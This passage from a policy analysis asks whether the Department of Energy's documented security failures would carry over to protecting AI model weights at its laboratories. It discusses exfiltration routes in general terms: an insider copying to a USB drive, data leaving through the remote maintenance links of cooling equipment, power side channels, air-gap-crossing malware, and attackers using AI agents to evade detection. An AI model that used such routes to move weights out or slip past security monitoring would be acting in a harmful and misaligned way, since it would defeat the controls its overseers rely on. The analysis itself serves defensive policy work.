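DOE's reliance on contractors' own assessments may do the most damage in the long run, because it can hide all the other weaknesses. GAO found the problem in contracts and interviews, and tests and inquiries also provide evidence of it. At Los Alamos in 2009, GAO's testers found numerous vulnerabilities that the laboratory's own tests had missed. At Y-12, reports based on contractors' assessments described the guards and equipment as performing well shortly before the break-in.

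A favorable report that misses a security hole can lead to stolen weights indirectly, because nobody fixes the hole. A contractor could report in good faith that it reviews all outgoing traffic when it has left one connection off its list, much as one DOE site accidentally left a range of addresses out of its scans.

RAND requires an outside organization to review and test the system from level 2 up. At level 3, it wants an elite outside team that has employee logins and can read the system's code. The SL5 draft is weaker on this point. It models its secure rooms on the government's standard for handling its most sensitive intelligence, but it lets an organization's own chief security officer or site security manager certify them. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance. DOE's experience suggests that it provides little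 assurance unless someone else checks a sample.

DOE already has outside testers in its Office of Enterprise Assessments, which can test classified systems without warning, so a laboratory with model weights wouldn't need a new inspectorate. DOE would need to ensure that its rule against duplicating contractors' own checks didn't prevent those tests.

### Slow rules and missing money

NNSA took seven years to replace its cybersecurity directive, and DOE took ten to replace its insider threat order. KPMG and the inspector general also found contracts and systems still under outdated requirements, and none of these problems concerned nuclear hardware.

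Slow updates to rules are a bigger problem for AI than for warheads, because the underlying facts change faster. RAND based its transfer limits on model size and on what experts in 2024 thought a thief would need to copy. It warned that the approach might fail if much smaller models became dangerous. Better compression could have a similar effect. If NNSA wrote a transfer limit into a directive and took seven years to update it, the limit would probably be wrong for most of that time.

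DOE could avoid this problem by putting only the method in the directive, such as a duty to recalculate the limit for each new model. But flexible rules have also caused problems at DOE, where contractors have read vague duties as no duty at all. A short directive with a fixed deadline for each recalculation would probably work better than a fixed limit or a general call for good judgment.

The role of funding is harder to judge. Officials complained about unfunded requirements in nearly every kind of audit, from the insider threat program to cybersecurity at Los Alamos, but they would benefit from bigger budgets. Still, DOE often added duties without working out what they would cost.

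This weakness might be less severe for AI models. The Genesis Mission has political support and corporate partners, and protecting one file on one machine is much cheaper than monitoring every classified network. But the money may go to computing, leaving security to be funded from existing budgets. Some protections also take years to buy. Thiergart and colleagues point out that organizations need to talk to chipmakers while a chip is being designed, because nobody can add the security features later. A laboratory that waits for an audit to reveal the gap would be too late to fix it in that generation of machines.

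### Weaknesses that probably don't carry over

The evidence is too weak to count DOE's failure to use its power to secretly exclude suppliers among the weaknesses that would carry over. GAO reviewed the power three times, but only by reading documents and interviewing officials, and it never showed that leaving the power unused had let in a dangerous supplier. The link to guarding weights is also weak, because the power helps only against companies that someone already suspects. The inspector general's finding that DOE had no accurate inventory of its critical software does carry over. RAND asks for a full software inventory at level 3, since a site can't remove a compromised program that it doesn't know it has.

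DOE's construction overruns are well documented, but an over-budget uranium building is very unlikely to lead to a stolen model. Delays could matter, though, if the building were meant to hold the weights. Level 5 calls for specially built rooms with shielding against eavesdropping on electronic emissions. If DOE finished them late, it might keep the weights in a less secure building in the meantime. Researchers at Los Alamos were eager to use o3 immediately, so DOE might not want to wait.

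NNSA's difficulty defining and listing the computers inside nuclear weapons would not carry over, because it arose from how unusual those devices and the weapons are, and no model's weights would be stored there. Confusion over who was responsible for securing those computers is a more general problem, but there is better evidence of it elsewhere.

### Cooling and power controls

Some operational technology, such as custom testers for weapon parts, exists only at weapons plants and doesn't matter for AI. Pumps, chillers and power equipment do matter, because every data center has them and a supercomputer can't run for long without them.

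The evidence that NNSA managed this equipment poorly comes from GAO's document audits and from outside studies that NNSA commissioned. There is no detailed public test of the equipment. Part of the cause is that NNSA was slow to set up a program and list its equipment. The rest is that some of the devices lack passwords or error logs. Neither cause is specific to nuclear work, and a commercial data center may have similar devices.

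An attacker could use this equipment to shut the model down, but to steal the weights they would have to get from it into the main network. RAND takes that route seriously. It says an organization should secure its whole supply chain, "be it software, hardware, or the air conditioners," and its list of past attacks includes one on the retailer Target that drew attention to heating and cooling systems open to remote access.

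Cooling equipment could also undermine a limit on outgoing data. Many manufacturers maintain their equipment remotely, and if the computers that hold the weights can reach such a connection, data could leave through it and bypass the limit. The simplest protection is to put cooling and power controls on a network with no connection to those computers. Sharing the equipment can still leak information, because variations in a computer's power use can reveal something about its work. Thiergart and colleagues require separate power conditioning for this reason, but they haven't yet settled how isolated secure areas need to be when they share power, cooling or fire suppression.

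### AI-assisted attacks on ordinary faults

Attackers now use AI, which makes ordinary faults more dangerous. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity*, published on November 20, 2026, describes how AI helps attackers work faster and more precisely, and write more convincing fraudulent messages. Some attackers let AI agents carry out several stages of an attack with little human help.

GAO gives two examples from industry reports. In February 2026, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services in a widespread attack. The attacker got into several devices using passwords stolen in earlier incidents, because the devices had weak passwords and didn't require a second proof of identity. In June, an attacker used AI agents to test malicious software against different security products and look for ways to avoid detection.

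The February attack didn't require any new kind of weakness. DOE's testers keep finding similar basic faults, such as factory-set passwords and missing patches. In a review, the National Academies expect AI to favor attackers in the near term, because it reduces the time, expertise and effort that attacks require. A fault that goes unfixed for a year is therefore probably a greater risk now than when GAO tested Los Alamos in 2009.

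Defenders can use the same technology, which seems suited to reviewing large volumes of outgoing traffic. But GAO found that AI security tools are difficult to test and that defenders lack data and guidance for using them. It suggested expanding the environments for testing AI and developing ways to govern its use in cybersecurity. The study doesn't seem to have been about protecting AI models themselves. EPTA's *Artificial Intelligence For Cybersecurity*, which appears to be a listing of the same project, gives four questions about attackers, defenders and policy, none of which mentions model weights.

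### Classified networks

Most of the recent test results come from unclassified networks, while a weapons laboratory would keep its most sensitive models on a classified one. This difference weakens the argument from those tests. An intruder on the internet can't send files out of a truly isolated network, so most of the transfer times would be irrelevant there.

But isolation doesn't remove the danger from insiders. An insider could copy the full terabyte in about half an hour to a portable drive that writes 500 megabytes per second. Los Alamos had open USB ports on classified computers at the time of the 2006 theft. In 2009, GAO considered a knowledgeable insider the main danger to the laboratory's classified network.

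Classified networks aren't always completely isolated, either. Researchers at Livermore and Sandia share Venado with Los Alamos, so some data presumably has to travel between the sites. Governments have also spent years developing malware that crosses into isolated networks on removable drives, and RAND's list of attacks includes examples.

The objection does not apply to models on unclassified machines. The Genesis Mission involves many laboratories that do open research, and the inspector general's tests cover the kind of network they use.

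### Auditing at DOE and at AI companies

DOE's faults are public because GAO and the inspector general look for them and publish the results. No public auditor tests AI companies' networks every year and reports how many old faults have come back, so DOE's long list of faults doesn't show that it guards secrets worse than an AI company would.

Outsiders learn about a company's security mostly from the company itself. They know, for example, that Anthropic limits outgoing data, but not whether the limit covers every connection or whether anyone has gotten around it. Companies hire outside testers, but the companies can usually decide what to publish. If GAO examined a leading AI company as closely as it examined Los Alamos in 2009, it would probably find many weaknesses.

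DOE also has some advantages that a company can't easily get. Its weapons laboratories have armed guards, security clearances and a counterintelligence office. Thiergart and colleagues doubt whether private background checks are good enough for level 5, and suggest that companies may need the government's help. Government contractors can also obtain encryption equipment that the National Security Agency has certified, which meets a higher standard than the draft requires of companies.

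The public evidence is therefore not enough to tell whether weights are safer at DOE or at a company. That may also be the wrong comparison for a company's model, because the company can keep its own copy. OpenAI presumably did so when it delivered o3 to Los Alamos, so a thief could now try either place. RAND makes the general point that good security around one copy doesn't help if a less secure copy exists elsewhere. Even if the laboratory is safer, the second copy adds some risk, and the benefits of having it there need to outweigh that risk.

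The comparison matters more for a model that DOE trains itself, because DOE can choose where to keep the only copy. DOE should then want the same information about a company's data center that Congress gets about DOE's own, and it could require that information in the contract.

### Closed recommendations

DOE could also reply that it has dealt with many of these findings, because GAO has closed all nine recommendations from its 2022 cybersecurity audit and five of the seven on insider threats. Some of the closures do change the conclusion, because the new rules spell out contractors' duty to monitor subcontractors and set deadlines for local groups to answer headquarters.

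DOE's record in tests is a reason for caution, though. In its evaluation for fiscal year 2021, the DOE Office of Inspector General (2022) thought DOE's actions should help improve security, but it still found weaknesses in all five areas it examined, from identifying risks to recovering from an attack. Many were similar in type to those found in earlier years. Four years later, 13 of the office's 33 findings were repeats.

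Most of GAO's closures rest on rules from late 2024, and no one has had much time to test whether they work. It would be reasonable to treat the dispute over subcontractors' duties as settled in the written rules, but to keep treating monitoring as unsolved until a site catches a tester trying to copy out a large file.
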